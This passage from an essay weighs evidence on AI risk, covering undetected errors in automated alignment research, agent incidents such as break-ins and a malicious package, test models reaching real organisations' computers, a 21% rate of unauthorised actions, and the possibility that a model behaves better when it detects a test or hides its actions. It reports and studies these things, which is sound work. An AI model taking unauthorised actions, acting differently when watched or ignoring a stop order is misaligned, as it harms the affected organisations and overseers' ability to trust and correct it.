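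This is the pattern one would expect if AI research speeds up before AI judgement about safety improves. Any harm would come from an ability the systems lack, and it may be hard to see. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it, because convincing results may contain errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. Nobody has reported such a case, but one would be difficult to report because the errors would go unnoticed.

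### How dangerous this makes them

The record so far does not show that partial solutions are extraordinarily dangerous. The known harm from the agents' own actions is a few break-ins, a malicious package and a false tip that went to a spam folder. Attackers seem to be exploiting about twice as many software flaws as before, which is a real harm, but defenders are also learning about far more flaws. In cryptography, the people who found the weaknesses told the government about them before any known attack used them.

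The record supports the weaker claim that partly general systems can already do serious damage if they have the wrong user or the wrong access, and that their developers often find out late. That is more than the sceptics of 2009 expected when they laughed at the idea of a simulated monkey breaking out of its playroom. Models that were supposed to stay inside a test reached real organisations' computers, although a person had left that access open.

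The evidence gives some support to two of the five ways in which partial solutions might end badly, pooled results and research without judgement. There is little evidence on programs that rewrite themselves, because people still supervise the work, and almost none on brain-like AI without human motives or on values that are nearly right. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that more capable systems will be safe, since Yudkowsky's fear was always about those.

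There would be more reason for alarm if an attacker used the December weaknesses before most of the internet had switched to the new standards, or if exploitation grew much faster than the number of recorded flaws, which would mean that attackers were gaining more from AI than defenders were. An agent that hid its actions or carried on after someone told it to stop, during ordinary work rather than a hacking exercise, would be worse than any incident so far, because Anthropic's reassurance rests largely on its models not having done this.

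Other observations would justify less. The UK institute could repeat its test on newer models, using a realistic imitation of the internet. If a model took no unauthorised actions in 300 runs, its true rate would probably be below 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5. However, a model that detected the imitation might behave better in the test than elsewhere. Developers could also show that they now detect incidents within hours. For research, the most useful result would be a model that matches experienced researchers on a much larger version of TASTE, followed by evidence that the proposals it selects work.
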